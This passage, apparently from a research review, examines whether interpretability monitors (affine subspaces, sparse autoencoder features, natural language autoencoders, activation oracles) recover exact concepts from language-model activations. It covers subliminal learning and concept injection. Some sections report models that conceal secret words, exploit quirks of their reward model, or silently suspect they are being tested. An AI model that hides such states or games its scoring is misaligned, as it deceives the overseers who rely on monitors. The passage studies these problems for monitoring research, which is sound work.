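MAxBench examines more directly what a model's representation of a whole category contains. Appapogu and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 sentences for each animal in a set of mammals, reptiles, birds, amphibians, fish and insects, with each sentence ending in the animal's name. They removed the name and recorded the model's activation at the point where it would predict the name. They did the same for countries, vehicles, plants, days and years.

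Most of the methods they compared represent animals as an affine subspace, meaning all points of the form

$$b + Lq,$$

where $b$ is the average animal activation, the columns of $L$ are between 1 and 16 directions, and $q$ says how far to move along each. The methods differ in how they choose $L$. One takes the directions of greatest variation, another the differences between class averages, and another the weights of a probe.

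To test a subspace, the researchers drew random points from it and mixed them into the model's activations while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model judged the answers. The concept score, from 0 to 2, measured whether an animal appeared, and the diversity score, also from 0 to 2, measured how evenly the answers covered different animals and different classes of animal. The overall score combined these with fluency and with how well the answer followed the instruction. These are averages over all the concepts for Gemma-3-1B:

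| Method | Concept | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine subspace from differences between averages | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, one cloud | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Random points around the average, no chosen directions | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Single direction from difference in means | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
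| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The other affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.58 overall. On larger models, prompting beat every other method on average. *MAxBench* attributes much of the advantage of affine subspaces to the offset $b$, because the same directions did worse when centred on zero.

In five of the ten versions of the data, the researchers withheld a whole class, such as all the birds, and in the other five they withheld individual animals from every class. They counted the animals in the steered answers that had not been in the training data. For Gemma-3-1B, the best affine methods produced 72 such animals on average, compared with 41 for the single direction. So a subspace built from some animals can lead the model to name others.

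This doesn't show that the subspace has a separate place for each animal. Once an activation is in the region for animals, the rest of the model may produce a particular animal for reasons unrelated to the activation's exact position. The diversity scores give this explanation some support. In Gemma-3-1B, random points around the average produced answers as diverse as those from the best-scoring subspace. The chosen directions instead improved the concept score, which measures whether an answer belongs to the concept. Overall scores also changed little between rank 1 and rank 16, whereas a noisy reader that had to identify individual animals would usually do better with more dimensions. In the other three models, random points did much worse overall, so the directions contribute more in those models.

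The scores also don't measure whether a particular point makes the model write a particular animal. One could test this directly by taking the average activation for "lion", keeping only the part inside the subspace, and checking whether the model then writes "lion" more often than "tiger". Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" was closer to this test because each replacement had its own correct answer. Even the raw activations may not always contain the intended animal. Gemma-3-1B's most likely next token matched the start of the animal's name in only 46.5% of the sentences, compared with 82.1% for Gemma-3-27B.

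*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, presented at ICML 2026, also models such concepts as affine subspaces and samples points from them. It evaluates subspaces by precision and recall over the whole concept, and both can be high even when the concept's individual members are mixed up with one another.

Weekdays offer a better hint that position matters. Because they have an order, Appapogu and colleagues could fit a smooth curve through the average activations for the days. On Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93 with all seven days and 1.84 when they withheld some. If Wednesday's activation lies between Tuesday's and Thursday's, a curve through those two should pass near it, so a geometric encoding would predict this small drop. But the score doesn't measure whether points near a withheld day's position produced that day in particular.

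### What one active feature tells a monitor

A monitor can also report the labels of a sparse autoencoder's active features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines what those features respond to when a concept varies continuously. Such concepts often form a curved shape, or manifold, in activation space. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, arranged by hue and lightness, and nearby points had similar meanings.

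Features can represent such a shape in two ways. A small fixed group can span it, so that the same features are active at every point and their strengths give the position, like coordinates. Or features can tile it, with each active on one patch. A spanning feature is little use alone because it is active for every colour, whereas a tiling feature shows which patch the colour is in, with a precision that depends on the patch's size.

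Bhalla and colleagues prove that spanning is possible when the shape lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace that exactly $k$ features span, every pair of features has a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$ (0.2 for $k = 3$), and the reconstruction is accurate. The proof assumes an idealised decoder, which a trained autoencoder only approximates. In artificial data with known shapes, autoencoders came closest to spanning when the number of active features was near the number of dimensions a shape needed.

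They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found a mixture of the two patterns, which they call dilution. Rebuilding a shape took many more features than the shape had dimensions, and the features covered overlapping patches of it. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of the temperature range, and a feature for extreme heat was active at the other.

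A patch can cover a single concept, or several that aren't similar. Some weekday features responded to only one day, so a monitor could name the day from one feature. Most of the autoencoders learned some year features for the last digit and others for the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 would respond to 1957 and 1987 but not to 1958. Within a century, either kind of feature gives about 3.3 bits of information about the year, and the two together identify it exactly.

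An inactive feature is also weak evidence that a concept is absent, because another feature may cover the part of the concept that the text expresses. This could help explain why Wu and colleagues, who used one feature per concept, found poor detection scores. A monitor could combine features, but its developers would first have to identify which ones belong together. Grouping them by the cosine similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues did to find the weekday circle, failed here for colours, days and temperature, because features for adjacent patches did not reliably point in similar directions. Grouping features by which ones were active together worked better, though Bhalla and colleagues consider even this unreliable when one feature responds to several unrelated things.

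The patches also depend on the autoencoder. Different designs divided the same space of weekdays along different boundaries. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that each design assumes a certain arrangement of concepts and detects the concepts that fit it. All the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues analysed explained more than 85% of the variance in activations, so when a monitor reports "cold weather" for a text about −20 °C, the more exact temperature may still be recoverable from the strengths of the other active features.

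## Do monitors that describe activations in words get details right?

A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe an activation in ordinary words. It doesn't choose from a list of labels fixed in advance, such as "cold weather". For a text about an emerald, it could write "a gemstone", "emerald" or "an emerald ring at an auction in Geneva". Its descriptions can be more exact than any label, but they can also contain made-up details.

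### From a vector to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a verbaliser that Anthropic trains without labels for what an activation contains. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, two adapted copies of the language model under study work as a pair:

1. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector. The activation $h$ takes the place of one token in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes a description $z$, a few short paragraphs long.
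2. The reconstructor gets only the description. It has the same design as the original model but stops at the layer that $h$ came from. A final linear step turns its own last activation into a guess, $\hat h$.
3. Training changes both copies to bring the guess closer to $h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better guesses more likely.

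Training compares vectors of equal length, so only the angle between them counts, and the error is proportional to $1 - \cos(h, \hat h)$.

This error can be low even if the description is unreadable or false. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in activations after the first stage and 60% to 80% by the end.

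### Right theme, wrong details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions were false by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into separate claims and checked them against the document. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about specific details, such as names or quotations, and most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For a document about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the document doesn't mention.

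A vague claim is true of more texts than a specific one, so vague claims would be right more often even if the verbaliser guessed everything. Their higher accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the monitor recovers the region of concept space and misses the exact concept.

A second experiment tested which claims the reconstructor relies on by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most, deleting a false but related claim worsened it less, and deleting an unrelated false claim worsened it least. Individual documents often departed from this pattern.

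A false claim can help, as the toy colours show. Suppose the activation contains the emerald direction, (3, 0, 1), and the reconstructor turns each colour name into that colour's direction.

| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| no colour mentioned | (0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| "lime" | (3, 0, −1) | 4 |
| "a green" | (3, 0, 0) | 1 |
| "emerald" | (3, 0, 1) | 0 |

"Lime" is false, but deleting it raises the error from 4 to 10 because the word also conveys that the colour is green. A verbaliser unsure of the shade would do better still by writing "a green". Training nevertheless didn't replace doubtful details with general terms, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the reconstructions improved. This may be partly because the instructions for writing the first-stage summaries invited specific examples from the text.

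When the NLA repeated a claim across several of a document's last ten tokens, the claim was more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and recurring details.

### Which activation, or which claim?

A reader can use a monitor's description of an activation in two ways: to identify the activation from a set, and to discriminate between a true claim about it and a close but false alternative. Denamganaï tested these uses separately on the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B, using activations from the ends of 40 chat conversations.

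Testing enough human readers would have been slow, so Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a surrogate listener. It turns a candidate description $c$ back into a vector, and the score is the cosine similarity of that vector with the real activation:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(\text{reconstruction from } c,\; h).$$

The listener picks the description with the higher score. It has an advantage over a person because it was trained alongside the verbaliser and its score uses the real activation, which a person would never see.

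Denamganaï treats the NLA's own description as the true one and compared it with three kinds of alternative. The first kind described other activations. The second kind, called matched distractors, were false descriptions that differed from the true one in a single claim. For example, one distractor changed the user's business from trademark compliance to copyright compliance and left the other eight claims alone. The third kind replaced one word mechanically, without ensuring that the resulting claim was false.

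| Alternative | How often the true description won |
|---|---|
| description of another activation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
| matched distractor | 60.2% |
| mechanical swap of one word | 48% to 51% |

The result for matched distractors comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the listener may have been guessing. Denamganaï reads the result as a weak signal of truth because accuracy on the mechanical swaps was no better than chance, but the intervals for the two results overlap. Distractors with two or four false claims were not clearly easier to reject.

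The listener could still match the distractors to the right activation. It picked the correct one out of 40 for 95.0% of the original descriptions and 94.9% of the distractors.

The angles explain why the listener did so well with descriptions of other activations and so badly with matched distractors. On average, the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved it by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error, which barely increases the error. In the same way, someone 22 metres from a target who steps 1.6 metres to the side ends up 22.06 metres away. Matched distractors increased the error by only about 0.06 degrees, whereas a description of another activation increased it by 23.9 degrees.

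### Is the failure due to a private code?

A different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the distractors, which might be why the reconstructor struggled with them. Two models trained together can develop a private code, in which words or phrases have meanings specific to that pair. Qwen's edits might have disrupted such a code, regardless of how they changed the description of the conversation.

Denamganaï tested this by having the outside model reword descriptions from 60 conversations without changing their claims. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the distance to another activation's description. Shuffling the original words moved it 15.2%, so the pair depended more on word order than on particular words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

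The control doesn't entirely rule out a private code. About 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction by more than a quarter of the distance to another description, and their wording didn't show which ones would. The outside model and the NLA also share their original training, so they could share some conventions. But the distractors kept at least 96% of the verbaliser's own words, so foreign wording is unlikely to explain the result.

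The rewrites also show that the score is much more sensitive to wording than to truth. A light rewording that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times the increase from introducing a false claim while leaving the rest of the wording unchanged.

### How far the result reaches

Denamganaï studied one released NLA in a single run. All the claims were about the content of a conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it. The result doesn't show how well an NLA describes what a model plans or believes, which is what people would most want to learn from a safety monitor.

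The experiment also assumes that the verbaliser's own description is true, although Anthropic found that such descriptions contain many false claims. If a distractor changes a claim that was already false, both versions are false and the listener can only guess. If this happened in half of the comparisons, an overall success rate of 60.2% would mean a rate of 70.4% on claims that were true. The actual proportion is unknown, but any such cases make the NLA look worse at discrimination than it is.

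Cosine similarity may not be the best way to detect differences in the reconstructor's output. Denamganaï trained a small, low-rank probe on that output to tell original descriptions from reworded ones. The probe succeeded 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for cosine similarity, even though it used fewer dimensions. The test did not measure whether the probe could tell true descriptions from false ones, and Denamganaï has not yet tried the probe on matched distractors.

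### Why low rank isn't needed to explain it

A projection that merged "trademark" with "copyright" would produce this pattern of results, but so would the training objective alone. Training scores each description by how well it rebuilds one activation, and never tests whether the description rules out a near alternative.

Denamganaï's averages allow a rough calculation of how much the objective cares about each kind of mistake.

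| Description | Angle from the real activation | $1 - \cos$ |
|---|---|---|
| the verbaliser's own | 22° | 0.0728 |
| matched distractor | 22.06° | 0.0732 |
| another activation's | 45.9° | 0.304 |

The penalty for describing the wrong activation is nearly 600 times the penalty for getting one detail wrong. Capturing the overall theme slightly better can therefore outweigh a false detail, even if the activation clearly distinguishes the true detail from the false one.

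A different objective could compare the two directly. Denamganaï suggests adding a term that is zero only when the true description beats every distractor by some margin $\gamma$:

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - \text{score(true)} + \text{score(best distractor)}\big).$$

With a margin of 0.1, the matched distractor in the table would receive a penalty of 0.0996, close to the maximum of 0.1 for a distractor that scores no higher than the true description. Nobody has yet reported training an NLA this way.

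Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a philosophical version of the same argument. They imagine a description with two claims: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation. The second could then be false without hurting the reconstruction, or could hurt it by an amount that depends only on how far its words shift the vector. They point to Anthropic's deletion experiment, in which false claims close to the topic helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

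Šekrst and Geld apply the argument to one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The signs became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that more realistic prompts would have the same effect on a representation of "this prompt looks artificial", which is a close alternative to "this is a test".

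Their argument is compatible with details affecting reconstruction. In one of Anthropic's case studies, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the NLA's description to be about a mouse, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This edit was much larger than a one-word change, because the researchers changed everything connected with the rabbit, including replacing its carrots with cheese.

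### What happens when the reward changes

If the objective causes the wrong details, changing it should change the descriptions even when the activations stay the same. Three sets of experiments are relevant to this prediction.

The first changed the starting point of NLA training. Denamganaï reports that Zhang and Turner began with implausible explanations instead of the usual summaries. By the end of training, this NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as a standard one, explaining 68% of the variance compared with 70%. But a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA, which had started at 21%. The judge rated plausibility rather than factual accuracy, and nobody has validated it. Even so, the two NLAs earned nearly the same reward with descriptions that differed greatly in plausibility.

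In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) changed the reward by having a language model reward accurate claims and penalise false ones throughout training. False claims became rarer, but largely because the descriptions became vaguer. For example, one document described a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the retrained one described an academic event about Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

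Both NLAs read activations from the same model, but one gave the wrong member of the right category and the other gave only the category. A region-level report can therefore result from how an NLA trades off accuracy against detail, even when the signal is the same. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the accuracy reward only for the last 50 steps, claims became substantially more accurate with much less loss of detail.

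Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used copies of a model that had each learned to conceal a different secret word, such as "moon" or "salt". They gave the same prompt to a copy and to the original model, subtracted the original's activation from the copy's, and passed the difference to the verbaliser. They then trained the verbaliser further, with a bonus for each description that contained the copy's secret word.

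On seven secret words left out of this training, the share of descriptions naming the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The signal hadn't changed, so the verbaliser must previously have missed detail in it. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The remaining failures could occur because the signal lacks the detail or because the verbaliser needs better training.

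Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried penalising wrong secret words. At some positions, the validation score rose to about 45% within 100 steps and then fell back, while the descriptions referred more often to secrets and guessing games in general. They suggest that a general description had become the safer answer, much as the penalty on false claims made descriptions vaguer in Bazzani and Mossing's experiment.

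### Wrong words that aren't near misses

If a monitor recovers regions of concept space, its wrong answers should be close to the right one. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked how often descriptions of each copy mentioned the secret words of the other 19. They rarely did, except for "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". With Qwen2.5-7B, descriptions mentioned "book" for 40% of the activation differences from copies with a different secret word.

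"Book" isn't especially close to "salt" or "flame", so these errors look like a default answer. The earlier noise model assumed that all concepts were equally likely, but a monitor that assigns a higher prior probability to some words will tend to produce them when the signal is weak, and "book" is a common word. This explanation is an inference, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't compare the errors with word frequency or similarity in meaning. It is also consistent with a smaller error in the verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, which, before the extra training, mentioned "leaf" in about 5% of descriptions for every copy in the test set, whatever the copy's secret.

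Their count includes only exact matches to the 20 secret words, so a description containing "jewel" when the secret was "gold" would be scored as a miss rather than a near miss. But the list contains some related words, such as "blue" and "green" or "song" and "dance", so a strong tendency to confuse such words should have shown up at least slightly in the count.

The same researchers also tested whether verbalisers could name the result of simple arithmetic on activations. They took the activation for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and checked whether the description mentioned "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the target word appeared in 80% to 87% of descriptions, depending on the model, when the activations came from the words' own positions. The subtracted word almost never appeared.

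Part of that success could come from listing related words, because the test counted a mention of the target anywhere in the description. The word in the place of "woman" appeared in 45% to 78% of descriptions. But among descriptions that mentioned neither of the two added words, 91% to 95% still named the target, so these verbalisers could often recover an exact word without naming its neighbours. The results depended heavily on position, and at the token that names the speaker of the next turn, the target appeared in at most 1.5% of descriptions.

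### Details that the text doesn't state

Bazzani and Mossing tested three attributes that have to be inferred from style, which is harder than naming a word the model has just read. The attributes were the native language of someone writing in English (nine options), the age group of a blogger (three) and the period in which a book was written (three). They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

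Qwen3-8B guessed each attribute either from the document or from only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random places in the document. It guessed more accurately from the descriptions with almost every one of the 32 wordings of the question. The descriptions therefore contained some information that the model didn't use, or couldn't report, when it read the document and was asked directly.

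Choosing correctly among nine languages takes up to 3.2 bits of information, which is more than a description of the general theme would usually supply. Accuracy alone doesn't show which languages are confused with each other. If Korean writers were mistaken for Japanese writers more often than for Arabic ones, the descriptions would contain information about a group of languages as well as, or instead of, the exact language.

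Broad categories were not always easier to get right. Longer training and better NLA designs did little to improve accuracy on age, which had only three groups. Claude Opus 4.8, working from the documents themselves, was also much worse at guessing age than native language, so the model's activations may contain little information about age. Accuracy on a book's period improved early in training, then declined while the reconstructions kept getting better. The verbaliser evidently replaced some information it had reported earlier with information that was more useful for reconstructing the vector.

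In one of Anthropic's tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit 47 quirks of the system that scored its answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An NLA two-thirds of the way through the model's layers often mentioned individual quirks but not the general idea of exploiting the scoring system, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. An NLA just before the middle layer did mention the general idea, and sometimes named the fictional study that had taught the model about it.

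Bazzani and Mossing found that depth mattered in a similar way for secret words. For six of them, including "snow" and "ship", their ordinary NLA named the word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. An NLA given activations from 28 layers at once did better on these words than the ordinary one.

Averaging activations over more tokens before describing them made the NLA worse at recovering secret words, because it named them most often at the start of the assistant's reply and averaging diluted that signal. When the model had invented a fact, signs of the invention were present throughout the passage, so averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage.

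### Asking a question about an activation

Activation oracles receive an activation and a question about it, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train them on activations paired with questions that the researchers can already answer, often because an instruction in the original text determines the answer. A researcher can therefore ask about a specific detail that an NLA might leave out.

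But the question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. In one test, they asked an oracle why a model had answered as it did when a user wanted to bypass an electronic lock, and the oracle made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no question, so its description can't repeat details from one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an unprompted detail than to the same detail in reply to a leading question.

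A monitor can also be asked to choose between near alternatives. Denamganaï cites StateWitness, a reader that scores two opposite answers to a question about deception and uses the difference between the scores. Comparing a claim with its negation also avoids the need to choose a cut-off, because each score is judged against the other.

Probes have found concepts in activations that were missing from a trained activation reader's descriptions, so a concept's absence from a description is weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. Denamganaï describes a similar gap in work by Chalnev, who independently developed a version of the NLA. Descriptions from Chalnev's version identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

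## When a concept has been planted, do wrong readings land near it?

Researchers know what a monitor should read if they planted the concept themselves, whereas they can rarely be sure for an ordinary activation. They can then check whether the monitor's wrong readings still land in the right region of concept space. Researchers have planted concepts by training a model on the output of another model with a hidden preference, and by adding a concept vector to a model's activations and asking the model to name it.

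### A preference that travels through numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's preference from data that has nothing to do with that preference. Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, used a procedure like this:

1. Instruct a model to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher write lists of numbers, and discard any response that refers to owls.
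3. Train a copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers without the instruction.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than the original model did. The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start out as the same model, so the numbers don't contain a message about owls that any model could decode.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that what passes from teacher to student is mostly a single steering vector. They computed a teacher vector,

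$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction},\, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction},\, x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a request for numbers and $h$ is the activation. It is the average change that the instruction makes to the model's activations. They also computed a student vector, the average change that training makes to activations on the same requests. The two vectors were closely aligned. When the student instead trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

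Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Adding the vector to a model with no instruction produced numbers that passed on the preference. In the trained student, resetting the activation's component along the student vector to its original value removed more than half of the preference. One direction therefore accounts for much but not all of the effect.

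A signal with one direction has rank one, but it can still be specific to emerald, as a rank-one weight update can. Low rank would blur the concept only if every teacher's vector had to pass through the same few directions, and another experiment by Blank and colleagues makes that unlikely. They steered teachers with random vectors, which have no meaning, and the students' activations still shifted in the way the teachers' did. If numbers could carry only ten fixed directions, this shift should not have appeared, because activations in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models they studied, have 3,584 dimensions, and projecting a random vector onto ten of them keeps only about 5% of its length. However, they tried only a handful of random vectors, and a student could learn just part of each one and still show the alignment.

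Preferences passed to students only when training used low-rank updates to the weights, not when it could change every weight freely.

What a student learns may also not show in its answers. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a preference passed on more readily when the teacher vector could steer the original model towards that animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the teacher's numbers had any effect. In related experiments, students learned the teacher's vector even when it had little visible effect on what they wrote. A student that never answers "rabbit" might therefore still carry the rabbit vector, and a monitor reading its activations could find it.

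### Thirty teachers and thirty answers

Blank and colleagues measured only whether students acquired the teacher's own preference. Zhao and Zhong also recorded what happened to the other answers. In their colour experiments, they trained one student for each of 30 teacher colours and asked it ten questions about its favourite colour. They then calculated how much the training had changed the probability of each of the 30 possible answers. For teacher trait $z$ and answer $z'$, the entry in their trait-transfer matrix is

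$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student of } z}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{original}}(z' \mid q)},$$

where $q$ is a question. The unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

Some answers may become more likely under every teacher, and some teachers may make every answer more likely. To remove both effects, Zhao and Zhong double-centre the matrix. They subtract the row mean and column mean from each entry, then add back the mean of the whole matrix. The table shows invented gains for three colours before and after this step.

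| Teacher | Answer "emerald" | Answer "lime" | Answer "crimson" |
|---|---|---|---|
| emerald | 2 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 3 → −1 |
| lime | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 3 → −1 |
| crimson | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 | 6 → 2 |

Before centring, "crimson" gains the most under every teacher. After centring, each colour does best under its own teacher, and "lime" does better than "crimson" under the emerald teacher.

Zhao and Zhong built 30 such matrices for colours, animals and cities. They used five models with number lists, and for one of the models they also used other kinds of training data, including solutions to maths problems and Python code. They sorted each set of traits into six groups, such as hue families or regions of the world. Leaving out the teachers' own traits, they compared the average centred entry for two traits in the same group with the average for two traits in different groups. The within-group average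 was higher in all 30 matrices, by between 0.031 nats (a 3% change in probability) and 5.84 nats (a factor of more than 300). Random regroupings of the traits rarely did as well.

When planting a preference also changes other traits, those traits tend to be similar to the planted one. This is the best evidence so far that wrong readings land near the planted concept, but it is based on averages, and the students' answers are a very indirect measure of their activations.

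Two other counts show that exact recovery often failed, but they don't show that errors cluster. Each matrix has 30 teachers, which makes 900 cases. Some competing answer gained more than the teacher's own trait in 678 of them (75%), and a competitor from the same group did so in 508 (56%). If the gains had fallen in random order, the teacher's trait would have lost to at least one of its 29 competitors 97% of the time, and to at least one other member of its own group 80% of the time, so it did better than chance on both counts. The within-group averages test whether errors cluster.

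The pattern between groups was also more stable than the pattern between individual traits. Zhao and Zhong compared the matrices of different models that had learned from number lists:

| Traits | Correlation of group averages | Correlation of individual entries |
|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| animals | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| colours | 0.59 | 0.30 |

Colour transfer in one model predicts transfer in another fairly well for hue families, but much less well for particular colours. Part of this difference is expected, because a group average is less noisy than the individual entries.

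### From vermilion to scarlet

With the vermilion teacher, "red" had gained 10.89 nats by the end of training, a factor of more than 50,000, and "scarlet" had gained 6.21. "Vermilion" had gained only 0.16 nats, or about 17%. An observer who guessed the teacher's colour from the largest gain would choose red, which is in the right region but is the wrong concept.

Final probabilities give a different wrong answer from the same region. The student gave "scarlet" 83% of the probability it assigned to the 30 colours, "red" 17% and "vermilion" 0.0014%. The scarlet teacher's student also answered "scarlet", with 90%, so that answer barely helps to tell the two teachers apart. The scarlet teacher's student recovered the exact colour by final probability but not by gain, since "red" gained slightly more than "scarlet" (11.36 nats against 11.01).

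These results could arise even if the signal lost no detail. A student that had learned a precise vermilion vector might still say "scarlet", because "vermilion" is an unusual answer to a question about favourite colours. Double-centring corrects for an answer that becomes more likely under every teacher, but not for a common word that becomes more likely mainly under teachers of similar colours.

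Zhao and Zhong also tracked the effective rank of the uncentred colour matrix, which rose from 1.09 at step 43 of training to 4.74 at step 471. An effective rank close to one means that all 30 students had nearly the same pattern of gains. Before training, the model gave blue 88.5% of the probability it assigned to the 30 colours. By step 43, "blue" had become less likely for 29 of the 30 students, while most other colours had become more likely.

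When the matrix was closest to rank one, an observer could infer almost nothing about the teacher's colour, not even its hue family, from the largest change in the students' answers. The gains became more specific to each teacher as the rank rose. This resembles the coarse-to-fine learning that Saxe and colleagues derived, except that the early change was a general move away from blue rather than towards a broad category of colours.

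The final value of 4.74 is equally compatible with a matrix in which six hue families account for most of the variation and one in which a few directions that cut across the families do.

### Do the numbers blur the concept?

Near misses could arise as the preference passes through the numbers, or later, when the student turns what it has learned into an answer. Zhao and Zhong also took a measurement that involves no numbers, student or training. For each teacher, they averaged the change that its instruction made to the activations, added 30% of that vector to the original model at every layer, and asked the model the same questions about its favourites. The resulting gains form a second matrix.

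Across twelve settings with colours, cities, animals and trees, the second matrix correlated with the transfer matrix at $r = 0.35$ to $0.81$. The two matrices therefore share between 12% and 66% of their variation ($r^2$). For colours and number lists, the correlation was still 0.74 after Zhao and Zhong excluded each teacher's own colour.

Much of the confusion between similar colours therefore appears when the vector goes straight into the model. It can't all be due to detail lost in the numbers. It might instead come from overlap between the vectors of similar colours, or from the later layers, which turn a vector into a word. Zhao and Zhong acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and they haven't tested which of these signals causes the transfer.

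Token entanglement, an older explanation of subliminal learning proposed by Zur and colleagues, predicts a different pattern of errors. In this account, making one token more likely also makes an unrelated token more likely because their directions overlap. A teacher that loves owls might produce a certain number more often, and a student that learns to produce this number would then also say "owl" more often. The account doesn't require the number to be entangled with other birds, so it gives no particular reason for errors to land near the planted concept.

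Zhao and Zhong tested three measures based on entanglement. One checks whether a teacher more often uses the numbers that would lead the model to give a certain answer. In the same twelve settings, the three measures' correlations with the transfer matrix ranged from −0.13 to 0.44, and a measure based on the teacher's vector did better in every setting. Entanglement did somewhat better when the training data consisted of arbitrary single tokens instead of two-digit numbers, which take two tokens each. Blank and colleagues also cite Schrodi and colleagues, who found that students still acquired preferences after training without the entangled tokens.

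Zhao and Zhong also planted two colours at once by instructing teachers to love both. They compared 50 pairs of colours whose vectors pointed in similar directions with 50 pairs whose vectors pointed in opposing directions. Each student was compared with a control student, whose teacher loved two unnamed colours. One colour ended up above the control and the other below it in 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposed pairs. Colours with similar vectors therefore tended to rise or fall together, as members of a region would. However, they trained only one student per pair and didn't assign similarity at random.

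### Adding a vector and asking for its name

Concept injection plants a concept more directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) calculated a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activation after the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added a word's vector to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

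Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models that Lindsey tested made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" were the easiest to recognise.

A 20% success rate doesn't show how close the wrong readings are to the planted concept, because a model can fail by reporting nothing. It also doesn't show that the successes were exact. In one example, Lindsey injected a vector made by comparing text in capital letters with ordinary text, and the model identified it as related to loudness or shouting. He counts this as correct, and it is a sensible description, but it could also be a reading of the region around "capital letters".

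Lindsey points out that correct naming is the less surprising part of the result. The added vector pushes the model's output toward the concept, so the concept's name is likely to appear soon after a "yes" answer. The name might therefore come from this push alone, without a separate step in which the model reads its own activations.

### Three quarters of the wrong guesses were "apple"

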